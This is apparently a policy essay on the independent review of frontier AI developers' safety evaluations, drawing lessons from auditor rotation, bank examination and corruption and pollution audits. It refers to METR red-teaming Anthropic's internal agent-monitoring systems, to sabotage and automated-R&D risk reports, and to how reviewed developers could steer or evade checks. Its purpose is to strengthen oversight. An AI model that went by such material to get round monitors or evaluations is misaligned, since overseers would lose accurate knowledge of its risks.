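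Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods, during which a person who has moved between a reviewer and a developer cannot work on reviews of that developer. A long period would reduce the temptation to be lenient but also shrink an already small pool of reviewers. A ban on working for developers afterwards would make the job even harder to fill. A public register of reviewers' past employers would shrink the pool less, and would at least let readers see, for example, that half the team had recently worked for the company under review.

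### Other ways to choose and pay

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," he said in the interview, which appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The proposals differ on who would pay and whether the developer would still choose the reviewer.

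The smallest change would be to let a committee of the developer's board choose the reviewer. American listed companies already choose their financial auditors this way, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made the board's audit committee responsible for hiring them. This takes the decision away from the managers whose work is under review. But directors represent the company too, and may rely on those managers to draw up the shortlist. The reviewer would still know which company pays its fee.

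Koivula and Tlaie propose that the top AI companies each pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. When the proposal was written in 2025, such spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year per company, so each would have contributed about $10 million to $50 million. A nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling resources. It would also set assessors' qualifications, approve evaluation methods and limit how long an assessor could work with one company.

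Under this plan, no single developer could punish an assessor by ending its contract. Developers acting together might still be able to, because the proposal relies on voluntary contributions and asks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to recruit the founding members and provide the first money. The fund could also become too powerful. An assessor that falls out with one developer can look for work with another, but one that falls out with the only fund, perhaps over an approved method it thinks is weak, might lose all its work. A compulsory levy would stop developers from withholding contributions, but it would also increase the fund's power over assessors.

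Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient reviewer, and the Gujarat experiment included it. It works best when many reviewers can do the same job. OpenAI's four embedded evaluators have different specialities, and a lottery might send experts in the inner workings of models to test for biological weapons. A draw within each speciality would be fairer, but some fields might have only two or three qualified reviewers. New reviewers also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

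An insurer that had to pay for the harm a model caused would want to know the real risk. It could hire the evaluator or offer lower premiums to developers with good reviews. Koivula and Tlaie like this idea but see serious obstacles. Insurers can price car accidents because they are frequent and mostly independent, but an AI disaster could be global and hit many customers at once. An insurer would also care only about harm its customers were legally liable for, so strong liability laws would have to come first. Even then, it might prefer to exclude catastrophes from the policy, which would be cheaper than evaluating them.

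Investors or customers could pay for the review, as bond investors once paid for credit ratings. They want accurate information, but anyone can read a published report without paying, so each has a reason to let others pay. Keeping the report private would prevent this but defeat much of its purpose. Large investors might still commission reviews for their own use.

A government could pay the reviewer from taxes, as Britain does for its AI Security Institute. The reviewer would then have no commercial need to please developers, but it would be exposed to political pressure, because a government may want its country's AI companies to succeed or may cut the budget of an institute that embarrasses it. Public salaries also make it hard to compete for staff. Public funding doesn't guarantee access to unreleased models while testing is voluntary.

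Reform may not need to change who pays. A law could let a public body appoint the reviewer, set the fee and bill the developer. The developer could not then shop around, bargain over the price or dismiss a reviewer it disliked. This would copy the parts of the Gujarat reform that do not require an agreed measure of a model's true ability. The public body would need enough expertise to make good appointments. By contrast, the Illinois law and the compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act bill both leave the developer to hire its own auditor.

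## How long the same reviewer should stay

A reviewer that returns to the same developer every year learns which records tend to be incomplete and whom to ask about them. Its staff also get to know the people they are reviewing, and may get used to methods they would have questioned at first. A new reviewer has no friendships to protect or earlier opinions to defend, but can miss problems because it doesn't yet know where to look. In DeAngelo's terms, long service may make a reviewer more likely to find a breach but less likely to report it. We therefore can't determine from theory alone how long a reviewer should stay, but there is plenty of evidence from financial auditing.

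### Changing the firm or the partner

A company can change its audit firm, or keep the firm and change the lead partner, who runs the audit and is responsible for its opinion. A new partner inherits the firm's files and usually much of the team, while a new firm has to learn almost everything from scratch. Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, explains that American regulators limit only the partner's term, but the European Union limits both. The EU rules cover listed companies, banks and insurers.

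| Who must rotate | Longest term | Time away before returning |
|---|---|---|
| US lead partner | 5 years | 5 years |
| US audit firm | No limit | None |
| EU lead partner | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU audit firm | 10 years; member states may allow 20 after a public tender, or 24 if two firms audit jointly | 4 years |
| Chinese signing partner | 5 years | 2 years |

The American rule used to be looser. Until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a lead partner could stay for seven years and come back after two.

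### New audit firms in Italy

Italy has required companies to change audit firms since 1975. Compulsory changes make it easier to isolate the effect of changing auditors, because a company that drops its auditor voluntarily may be in trouble or in a dispute over its accounts.

Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that incoming audit firms worked 17 per cent more hours than normal in the first year and charged 16 per cent less, so they earned roughly 28 per cent less per hour. They later more than recovered the discount through higher fees. Outgoing firms worked as hard as usual in their final year but charged 7 per cent more. The quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years.

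The fees are consistent with DeAngelo's account of low bidding. The extra hours in the first year are decent evidence for the learning curve, which Simunic and Stein thought nobody had demonstrated.

But learning may not be the only reason audits improved with time. Italian auditors served three-year terms, which the client could renew twice. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) starts from the idea that auditors have a reason to please the client while they hope for renewal, but not in their third and last term. The researchers found that auditors became more cautious about profits in that term. Regulators should allow long stays if audits improve because auditors learn, but a fixed term that the client cannot extend would work better if they improve because the auditor has no renewal left to win.

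Another Italian study, *Mandatory Auditor Rotation, Audit Fees and Audit Quality*, found that audit quality improved after a change of firm, mainly through accounting adjustments that lowered reported profits. Researchers generally treat these adjustments as a good sign because managers more often want to inflate profits, but a new auditor who doesn't understand the business might also make them out of excessive caution. A review of earlier research by ICAS, the Scottish chartered accountants' institute, found the evidence on firm rotation and audit quality inconclusive. It found some evidence that rotation makes auditors appear more independent, which is easier to show than actual independence.

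### New partners in China and the United States

Outsiders normally see only a company's final accounts, not the errors that an auditor caught and the company fixed. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang used unusual Chinese data that records these audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts. They found that audits were better around a compulsory change of partner, with more corrections in the departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. The departing partner has a good reason to leave the files in order because a colleague will soon go through them, and that colleague brings a fresh view.

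The largest American study, Gipper, Hail and Leuz's *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), found almost no such benefit. It used confidential data from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, including 3,852 changes of partner, 62 per cent of them compulsory. It followed the same companies through the five-year cycle and checked for signs of poor auditing, including unexplained accounting adjustments, later corrections to published accounts and faults that inspectors found in the audit.

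On average, audit quality did not fall the longer a partner stayed, and it did not clearly rise when a new partner arrived. The test could have detected a change in accounting adjustments as small as 0.07 per cent of a company's total assets per year, or $700,000 for a company with $1 billion in assets. However, companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change of partner, which might mean that some new partners found old errors. The researchers still saw little support for a benefit from a fresh look, and the published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, repeats that conclusion.

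The audit firms seem to have worked to prevent a drop in quality when partners changed. Total hours were much higher in a new partner's first year and then fell steadily. At large, complex clients, the next partner often "shadowed" the outgoing one before the handover, so the extra work came a year earlier.

Changes of audit firm were more disruptive. In the first year after the 431 changes in the sample, PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find fault with the audit. These changes were voluntary, so some of the companies may have been difficult to audit anyway. Some early changes of partner followed bad audits. Where there was no ordinary explanation such as retirement, the year before the change had more corrections and inspection findings. A study that mixed these with compulsory changes could misjudge the effect of rotation, because existing problems had led to some of the changes.

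### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears when changes of firm are considered separately from changes of partner. Cameran and colleagues found that audits were weaker in a new firm's early years, and the inspection findings of Gipper and colleagues are consistent with this. The benefits found in China came from new partners. Pettinicchio and her co-authors studied Italian data from 2006 to 2012, when both firms and partners had to rotate, and found that any benefit probably came from the new partner. They could not tell whether the firm still needed to change, because a new partner might help only if a change of firm is also coming.

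Differences in legal oversight probably explain part of why findings from China and the United States differ. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014) studied 273 Chinese listed companies and found that audits improved in the three years after a compulsory change of audit partner. The improvement was greatest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. They found no improvement where legal institutions were stronger or a few firms dominated the market. American auditors already face lawsuits and regular inspections, so a new partner may have less to correct.

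The results also depend on the measure used. Lennox and colleagues could see errors that auditors caught before publication, while most of the American measures rely on errors that got through or on indirect signs in the accounts. If a new partner caught one more error in the draft, Lennox and colleagues' data would show it clearly, but the American measures might not show it at all.

The American result also doesn't support unlimited terms. Lead partners had to leave after five years, so the study could not measure the effects of longer terms. Rotation is not enough without other safeguards, since Gujarat's environmental auditors filed false reports despite a three-year limit.

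### Examiners who work inside banks

UA.News reported that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve assign a dedicated team to each of the largest banks. The examiners read internal risk reports throughout the year, meet managers and study selected areas, such as commercial lending, in depth. They give the bank a confidential rating and can require it to fix problems. The agencies generally move the lead examiner to another bank within about five years so that the examiner doesn't become too close to the bank.

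METR's arrangement with Anthropic resembles bank examination in access and continuity but not in authority. A bank can't refuse its examiners or choose them by name, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. However, METR can publish its conclusions, which bank examiners normally can't.

Examiners can also become too deferential to those they examine, a problem known as capture. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. One employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. This is one person's impression, but if it is even roughly right, a five-year limit would come far too late.

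A stronger study, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014), looked at American banks that federal and state examiners inspected alternately on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as the state examiners did. More lenient state supervision was associated with higher rates of bank failure. The researchers found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks, and pointed instead to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, a lack of resources.

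Alternating reviewers exposed a difference that would have stayed hidden if each bank had kept one examiner. The comparison worked because the reviewers used the same rating scale. If two AI evaluators used different tests and disagreed about a model, readers would struggle to tell whether one evaluator was lenient or the tests measured different things.

### Can six people cover a developer?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the bank comparison counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. Large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with training records, incident reports and test results while designing its own evaluations, so some things will go unreviewed. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become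 more capable, and would treat the current findings as pilot results.

Krell is right about coverage. Suppose a developer's staff write 1,000 incident reports in a year and the evaluators have time to read 50 of them, chosen at random. If 20 of the reports describe the same serious fault, the evaluators have about a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If only one report describes it, they have a 5 per cent chance. Following tips from employees instead of reading at random can improve these odds, but the evaluators can then infer less about the reports they did not read.

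A small team can still find real problems. In March, METR (2026) described an exercise in which one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, though none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Six people can therefore justify saying that they found particular faults, but could rarely justify saying that the company has no others.

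A small team loses a lot when someone leaves. Infobae reported that METR revised its view of possible bottlenecks several times during its 11-week study of Anthropic's pace. If Anthropic had switched evaluators halfway through, the new one might have spent most of the remaining time reaching METR's first, mistaken view.

### METR's growing familiarity with Anthropic

An American audit partner must leave a client after five years, which usually means five annual audits. METR published at least six pieces of work on Anthropic between October 2025 and November 2026, including reviews of several risk reports, the attack on the company's monitoring and the acceleration study. By number of reviews, METR has already passed that limit.

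Experience from an earlier review has helped METR. METR (2026) disclosed that its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report drew partly on non-public information from that earlier review. A new reviewer would have had to ask for this information and might not have known it existed.

So far there is little sign that METR has become less critical. It found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two critical reviews in six months are encouraging, but we can't tell from them how METR will behave after five years, or what it would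 have written if it had had no earlier relationship with Anthropic.

### Rotation with few evaluators

Requiring AI companies to change evaluators regularly is hardly practical today. METR is the only evaluator with Anthropic's highest level of access. SecureBio knows biology, but it could not simply take over a study of misaligned agents. CNA reported that Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. If a rule forced METR out next year, Anthropic would have to choose among less experienced organisations, and it could choose the most lenient. The finding that rotation did not help in Chinese audit markets dominated by a few firms is another reason for doubt, although the AI evaluation market is much smaller than any of those markets.

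The number of evaluators needed depends on whether they may move between developers. Suppose each developer hosts six evaluators for one year, and nobody may return to the same developer for two years. One developer would need 18 people over a three-year cycle. The same 18 could serve three developers at once by moving from the first to the second to the third, then back to the first. However, every developer would then let in people who had just learned its rivals' secrets. Audit firms manage this risk with confidentiality duties and separate teams. AI developers may find sharing evaluators harder to accept, since an evaluator can't forget a training method that would be useful to the next company.

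Rotating staff within one evaluator is easier than changing evaluators. METR could replace two of its six people at Anthropic every six months, so that each stayed for 18 months and four always had some experience. The new staff could shadow the old ones, as audit partners do at large clients. This would interrupt friendships between METR's and Anthropic's staff, but METR would still depend on Anthropic for access, and any mistaken view shared across METR would remain. CUHK Business School similarly warns that, among Chinese auditors, close ties between the outgoing and incoming partners may defeat the purpose of rotation, because someone who owes a colleague a favour may not want to expose that colleague's mistakes.

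Handover also requires permission to share what the first team learned. After the March exercise, METR's employee wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, but only some METR staff received a copy, which was redacted. A successor who can't read the full report has to rediscover some of its findings.

Two evaluators could also work on the same question for a while. Tapestry Networks, which brings together company directors, reported that enough overlap between outgoing and incoming audit firms helps transfer knowledge, especially if the new firm can review the old one's working papers. Overlap can also catch more errors. If each of two evaluators would find 60 per cent of faults and their misses were unrelated, together they would find 84 per cent. The gain would be smaller in practice because they may share tools, training and assumptions. OpenAI's four outside evaluators overlap little because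 they mostly study different questions.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators form consortia or subcontract work when no single organisation has all the expertise. A consortium could also train new reviewers by having an experienced evaluator lead the first review and a newer one lead the second, with each signing off on what they checked. This would cost more than a single review and require developers to give more outsiders access, but it would supply the replacements that compulsory rotation needs.

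Cooling-off periods apply to individuals. One type makes a reviewer wait some years before returning to a former client. The length of the wait matters. In China, where two years is enough, audit partners who returned tended to treat their old clients more favourably than other partners did. The other type applies when a reviewer takes a job with a client. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year.

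A one-year cooling-off period would have kept Joe Benton, who recently moved from Anthropic to METR, off reviews of Anthropic until much of his inside knowledge was out of date. The loss is real, but after a year fewer of the models and tests under review would be ones he had helped make. An evaluator could limit the loss by letting such a person brief colleagues on how the company keeps its records, while barring them from judging its results. A five-year period, as for American audit partners, would span many generations of models and keep scarce reviewers out of the work for little extra protection.

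## Whether more frequent checking makes results more reliable

Whatever the limit on a reviewer's tenure with a developer, more frequent reviews could shorten the time that a false result misleads people by getting it corrected sooner. In studies of company accounts, village roads and factory pollution, extra checks sometimes helped a good deal and sometimes very little, depending largely on which items the reviewers checked and what happened after they found a problem.

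### Four meanings of frequency

When people talk about how frequent checking is, they may mean any of four things: the reporting interval, the review interval (the time between one review and the next), the chance that any one result is checked, or whether the developer knows when a review is coming. Suppose a developer publishes a risk report every three months, and a reviewer comes once a year, on a date both sides know, and checks a random 10 of that year's 40 test results. The reporting interval is three months, the review interval is a year, and each result has a 25 per cent chance of being checked.

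The frequency of reviews, the share of results checked and the frequency of the developer's reports can each change independently. If a reviewer visits once a year and checks 10 of 40 results, each result has a 25 per cent chance of being checked. Quarterly visits would shorten the review interval, but that chance would stay the same if the reviewer still checked only 10 results over the year. Checking all 40 in a single annual visit would raise it to 100 per cent. If the developer switched to monthly reports and nothing else changed, it would publish more unchecked claims.

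More frequent reporting could even make results less reliable. A Cato Institute article (2020), from a libertarian think tank, argues that quarterly company reports may produce noisier data, so investors overreact to one-off events. Managers may respond by smoothing the figures with accounting tricks or by changing how they run the business. AI scores are noisy too. A model with a true success rate of 35 per cent would solve between 11 and 17 of 40 equally hard tasks only about three times in four, so monthly scores could rise or fall by chance when nothing had changed.

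*Consequences of Interim Reporting* (Kajüter, Lessenich and colleagues, 2022) draws on 112 papers published between 1961 and 2020 and finds no clear evidence that more frequent company reports bring strong benefits in capital markets, such as easier trading in the shares. More frequent reports do seem to mean stricter monitoring, especially where other monitoring is weak, but they can also encourage short-term decisions.

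### Reviewing company accounts between annual audits

The most direct evidence on how often to review comes from companies that publish accounts every quarter. Some have their auditor review each set as it comes out. In these interim reviews, the auditor mostly questions managers and looks for figures that seem unusual. Unlike in the annual audit, the auditor does not normally count stock or ask outsiders to confirm what the company says.

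Companies in the United States could once choose to have their quarterly figures reviewed at the end of each quarter or all together at the end of the year. *The Effect of the External Accountant's Review on the Timing of Adjustments* (Ettredge, Simon and colleagues, 2000) compared 131 companies reviewed every quarter with 69 reviewed only at year-end, using accounts from 1989 and 1990. It examined non-routine adjustments (unusual entries such as the cost of discontinuing part of a business). According to *Benefits and Costs of Auditor's Assurance* (Bédard and Courteau, 2013), the companies with quarterly reviews recorded a higher proportion of these adjustments in the first three quarters and a lower proportion in the fourth.

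Investors in those companies therefore learned about problems sooner, but the result does not show that quarterly reviews caught errors the annual audit would have missed. The companies were also not randomly assigned a type of review, so those with quarterly reviews may have kept better books anyway. The researchers had to ask companies which type they had, and about half returned the questionnaire.

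In a 2015 journal article, Bédard and Courteau looked for similar benefits among companies listed in Canada in 2004 and 2005. Regulators there encouraged interim reviews but did not require them, and companies that had no review had to disclose this. About 59 per cent of the companies had reviews.

When Bédard and Courteau compared companies with similar characteristics, they found no statistically significant difference in accounting quality between those whose auditors did interim reviews and those whose auditors did not. Audit fees were about 18 per cent higher with the reviews. Across all the companies, unexplained accounting adjustments in the first three quarters were lower with reviews, averaging 3.1 per cent of assets against 4.4 per cent without. But the companies with reviews were also about ten times as large on average, and large companies tend to have better internal controls.

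Other measures produced the same result. The researchers repeated the American test of when adjustments appear in the accounts and found no effect. An effect should have been easier to see in Canada, because the Canadian comparison group had no review of its quarterly figures, whereas the American one had a late review.

Bédard and Courteau suggest several explanations. The minimum procedures for an interim review may be too light. Some companies without a formal review had their auditor look at large transactions during the year, which would narrow the difference between the groups. New controls after the Enron scandal may have made the reviews redundant. Canadian auditing standards also barred auditors from letting companies publish the review report, so an auditor that missed an error was less likely to be sued by investors. A reviewer of AI safety evaluations that reported every month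 but only to the developer would similarly have less to fear from outsiders if it missed an error. The researchers also acknowledge that their methods may have missed a real effect.

Interim reviews may help more when managers have a particular reason to inflate profits. *Asymmetric Monitoring of Quarterly Financial Statements by Big 4 Auditors* examines listed companies around the time they sell new shares, when higher profits can bring a better price. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made quarterly reviews compulsory in 2000, and upward manipulation of profits around these sales then fell significantly, mainly among clients of the four largest audit firms. But Enron's collapse and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act soon afterwards also gave managers and auditors reasons to be careful, so the reviews may not explain the whole decline. If timing matters, reviewing AI evaluation results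 just before a developer decides whether a model is below a capability threshold might do more good than reviewing them at regular intervals.

Kajüter, Klassmann and Nienhaus, in *Do Reviews by External Auditors Improve the Information Content*, found that share prices reacted more strongly when companies published interim statements that an auditor had reviewed. This suggests that investors found the reviewed statements more informative, but price reactions do not measure whether the figures were right. Filip (2016), in *Discussion of “Do Reviews by External Auditors Improve the Information Content”*, linked the question of whether these reviews should be compulsory to the question of whether interim statements should be. Reviewing an interim statement will not have much value if the statement itself has little.

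The 2022 literature survey called it surprising that existing research does not find that interim assurance improves the quality of interim reports. The American studies are a reason not to rule out a benefit entirely, but the case for frequent light reviews is weak. Such reviews may also delay reports, and Bédard and Courteau cite an estimate that they do so for quarterly reports containing unusual items.

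### Certain audits for village roads in Indonesia

More frequent checking can also mean that any one item is more likely to be checked. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested an extreme version of this in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using a government grant of roughly $8,800. The people running a project could steal from it by billing for rocks that never arrived or by claiming wages for villagers who had worked for free.

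Government auditors normally visited about 4 per cent of these projects. Before construction began, 283 randomly chosen villages learned that auditors would certainly come, while the other 325 kept the usual 4 per cent chance. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a public village meeting.

To measure theft independently, Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. His team also collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned, then compared the road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Because some sand and gravel always disappears during construction, the team built four short roads of its own to measure normal losses.

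| Spending the engineers could not account for | Usual 4% chance of audit | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| Road only | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Road and related works, such as culverts | 29.1% | 19.9% |

The fall of 8.5 percentage points for the road alone narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.058), but the fall for the road and related works meets it (p = 0.034). When Olken compared villages only within the groups he had used for randomization, the effect on the road alone shrank to 4.8 points and could have been due to chance, partly because this method in effect discarded 13 of the 50 groups. The effect on the road and related works persisted, with a fall of 9 points.

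Most of the reduction in theft seems to have come from the threat of an audit. In most of the villages promised an audit, the auditors came only after the engineers had measured the road, so their visit could not have affected the measurements. The effect was not significantly different in the smaller number of villages that also had a visit during construction. Even a reviewer with a poor reputation could deter some theft. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary from a research network that runs randomised trials, notes that many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt.

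Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but most were procedural. In 38 per cent of villages, for example, officials had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and in 17 per cent they lacked enough receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious but does not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimated that only about 6 per cent of spending went missing in those villages. He concluded that harsher penalties and public reporting could make frequent audits more effective.

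Some of the misconduct may also have moved to places the auditors did not check. Villages had received a letter saying what the audit would cover, and the auditors did not examine whom the project employed. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in the others. Olken found some evidence that they got the jobs as favours rather than because they were better workers. Similarly, an AI developer that knew a reviewer would check only its hacking tests could choose the methods that gave the most favourable results in its biology tests.

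The results provide little evidence about surprise visits, because every village in the audit group expected the auditors. Advance notice may have mattered less here than elsewhere, since a village cannot easily add rocks under a finished road. A developer with two weeks' notice could tidy its records much more easily, although it could not hide how a model had behaved in past tests if the reviewer had secure copies of the logs.

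Olken estimated that the audits brought a net benefit of about $250 per village. He thought a 25 or 50 per cent chance of an audit might achieve most of the gain at lower cost, but he did not test this. He also warned that the experiment was short, and that villages may find it easier to bribe auditors who keep coming back. He suggested rotating auditors frequently, or doing fewer audits with heavier penalties.

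Official audits can also weaken other kinds of checking. Olken had separately invited more villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the money, but on average this had little effect on theft. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) built on his experiment and found that encouraging villagers to take part reduced missing spending, but only where no audit was under way. People may see less reason to watch a project if they think an auditor is already doing so. Outside researchers who test AI models in their own time could react to official reviews in the same way, which would offset some of the reviews' benefit.

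### Extra inspections in Gujarat

The regulator in Gujarat that took part in the experiment on auditors' pay also sends its own inspectors to factories. In a separate experiment with 960 industrial plants, the regulator inspected a random group more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018; summarised by J-PAL) reports that the inspection rate doubled but that these plants complied only slightly better with pollution limits.

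The inspectors carried out the extra visits. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, those with emissions of five times the limit, and counting visits and citations would not have revealed this.

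The researchers think the extra visits achieved little because they went to the wrong plants. The experiment required the regulator to assign these visits at random. Normally, the regulator chose which plants to inspect and concentrated on those it suspected most. Duflo and colleagues found that half of all plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

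In a hypothetical group of 100 plants, five are extreme polluters, and a regulator can make 20 more visits. If it picks 20 different plants at random, it will reach one of the five on average. If it picks the 20 it suspects most, and those include three of the five, it will reach three times as many.

Penalties made the difference larger, because a visit that found only a small breach seldom led to a severe penalty. In the 2014 version, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost the plant about half as much as one elsewhere. In the 2018 paper, they used the experiment and a model of the regulator's decisions to estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

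The threefold figure depends on the model. The researchers hypothesize that poor targeting explains the weak result, but they did not test this with a third group in which the regulator could choose where to send the extra visits. Still, their explanation fits the rise in citations, the failure to find more extreme polluters, and the auditor experiment, in which the dirtiest plants cleaned up most.

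A reviewer of AI evaluations could target its work in a similar way. It might start with scores just below a threshold, tests where the developer changed the harness partway through, and abilities that have improved quickly since the last model. Its choices would not have to be very good to beat a random draw, since the researchers found that even the Gujarat regulator had poor information about pollution.

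Random checks are still useful, because a reviewer that checks only the results it suspects never learns about errors in the others. A reviewer that can make ten checks could check the eight results it trusts least and two chosen at random from the rest. If the random checks turned up serious errors, the reviewer would know that it had been checking the wrong results.

### A second review or a more independent reviewer

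A funder who wants better assurance could pay for a second review each year or try to make the existing reviewer more independent. DeAngelo's definition, in which audit quality depends on both finding a breach and reporting it, allows a rough comparison of the two options. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI reviewers.

Suppose a developer has published a false result and not corrected it. The reviewer depends on the developer's fees. As in the earlier example, the reviewer has a 0.8 probability of detecting the error and a 0.5 probability of being willing to report it, so one review has a 0.40 probability of exposing the error.

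With two reviews, the chance of detecting the error at least once rises to 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96. But the reviewer is still willing to report with a probability of only 0.5, so the chance of exposure is 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.48. If the money instead bought enough independence to raise willingness to 0.9, a single review would expose the error with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In general:

chance of exposure = willingness × [1 − (1 − detection)ⁿ], where n is the number of reviews

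This result depends on the assumption that a reviewer's willingness to speak up is fixed. A reviewer that would keep quiet after the first review would also keep quiet after the second, so no number of reviews can raise the chance of exposure above 0.50. If the reviewer decided independently after each review, with the same 0.50 probability of speaking up, repeated reviews would help much more.

| Number of reviews | Fixed willingness of 0.5 | Fixed willingness of 0.9 | Willingness of 0.5, decided afresh each time |
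|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Fixed willingness is the more natural assumption when the same reviewer returns to a client, because the fees and friendships that reduced it at one review will probably still be there at the next. The last column is closer to what happens when a different reviewer comes each time and one reviewer's willingness is unrelated to another's, which would not be the case if the developer picked them all for their leniency.

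A second review is more useful when the detection rate is low. If each review had only a 0.2 probability of detecting the error, one review by the dependent reviewer would expose it with a probability of 0.10. A second review would raise this to 0.18, the same as raising willingness to 0.9. Below that detection rate, the second review would raise the probability more. Reviews of capability evaluations could well be in this range, since an ability that nobody has managed to bring out is hard to detect.

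The calculation also assumes that the two reviews miss errors independently. If both used the same poor harness, the chance of exposure would stay near 0.10. A second review is worth much more if it uses different tools or covers different records.

Extra reviews could also make the reviewer less independent if the developer pays for each one. Suppose a second annual fee made the reviewer more anxious to keep the client and cut its willingness to report an error from 0.5 to 0.4. With the original detection rate of 0.8, two reviews would find the error with a probability of 0.96 and expose it with a probability of 0.96 × 0.4 = 0.384, slightly less than the 0.40 from one review.

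The arithmetic leaves out deterrence, which was probably the main benefit in the Indonesian villages. A developer that expects a check may run its tests more carefully and so never publish the false result. But deterrence also depends on the reviewer's willingness to report problems, since a developer has little to fear from a reviewer it expects to keep quiet.

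## How often AI evaluation results are reviewed and how fast they go out of date

An evaluation result can be correct when a developer publishes it and misleading a few months later. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. How often a reviewer should check the results therefore depends on what is changing at the developer and on how long the reviewer takes to publish.

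### Why a correct result goes stale

Suppose a reviewer confirms that a model solved 14 of 40 hacking tasks. A month later, the developer finishes training a stronger model. The score is still accurate for the old model, but it no longer describes the company's best model at hacking. Something like this happened at Anthropic in 2026. Its August risk report covered models up to 15 July. By November, when METR reviewed the report's section on automated research, two more unreleased models had finished training, according to dates in The Indian Express.

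The score can also go out of date while the model keeps its name. The developer may train the model further or give it a better harness with new tools. Or someone may find a way to prompt the unchanged model so that it completes 20 tasks. In that case the model already had the ability and the first estimate was too low, but anyone who relied on the 35 per cent figure is as misinformed as if the model had changed.

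Wider internal use of an AI system changes the risk even if its evaluation score stays the same. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of coding agents at $2,400 a day in October, up 62 per cent in one month. For researchers at the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 and had doubled. A reviewer who judged in September that the agents could do limited damage because staff gave them limited work would have needed to reassess that judgement in October.

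Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. In May 2025 Anthropic began running classifiers that block its models from helping with biological weapons. They did not run for the next eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, and about 133 million conversations went through unfiltered, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider these platforms as a source of risk, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Any finding that assumed the classifiers covered all traffic was wrong from the start. Anthropic later had a model search all the affected conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as suspicious, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, and the company found no clear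 malicious use.

### The developers' own schedules

Early safety policies tied testing to computing power. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and also every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Its October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but allowed six months' worth of such gains to build up before new tests. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for tests after every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress.

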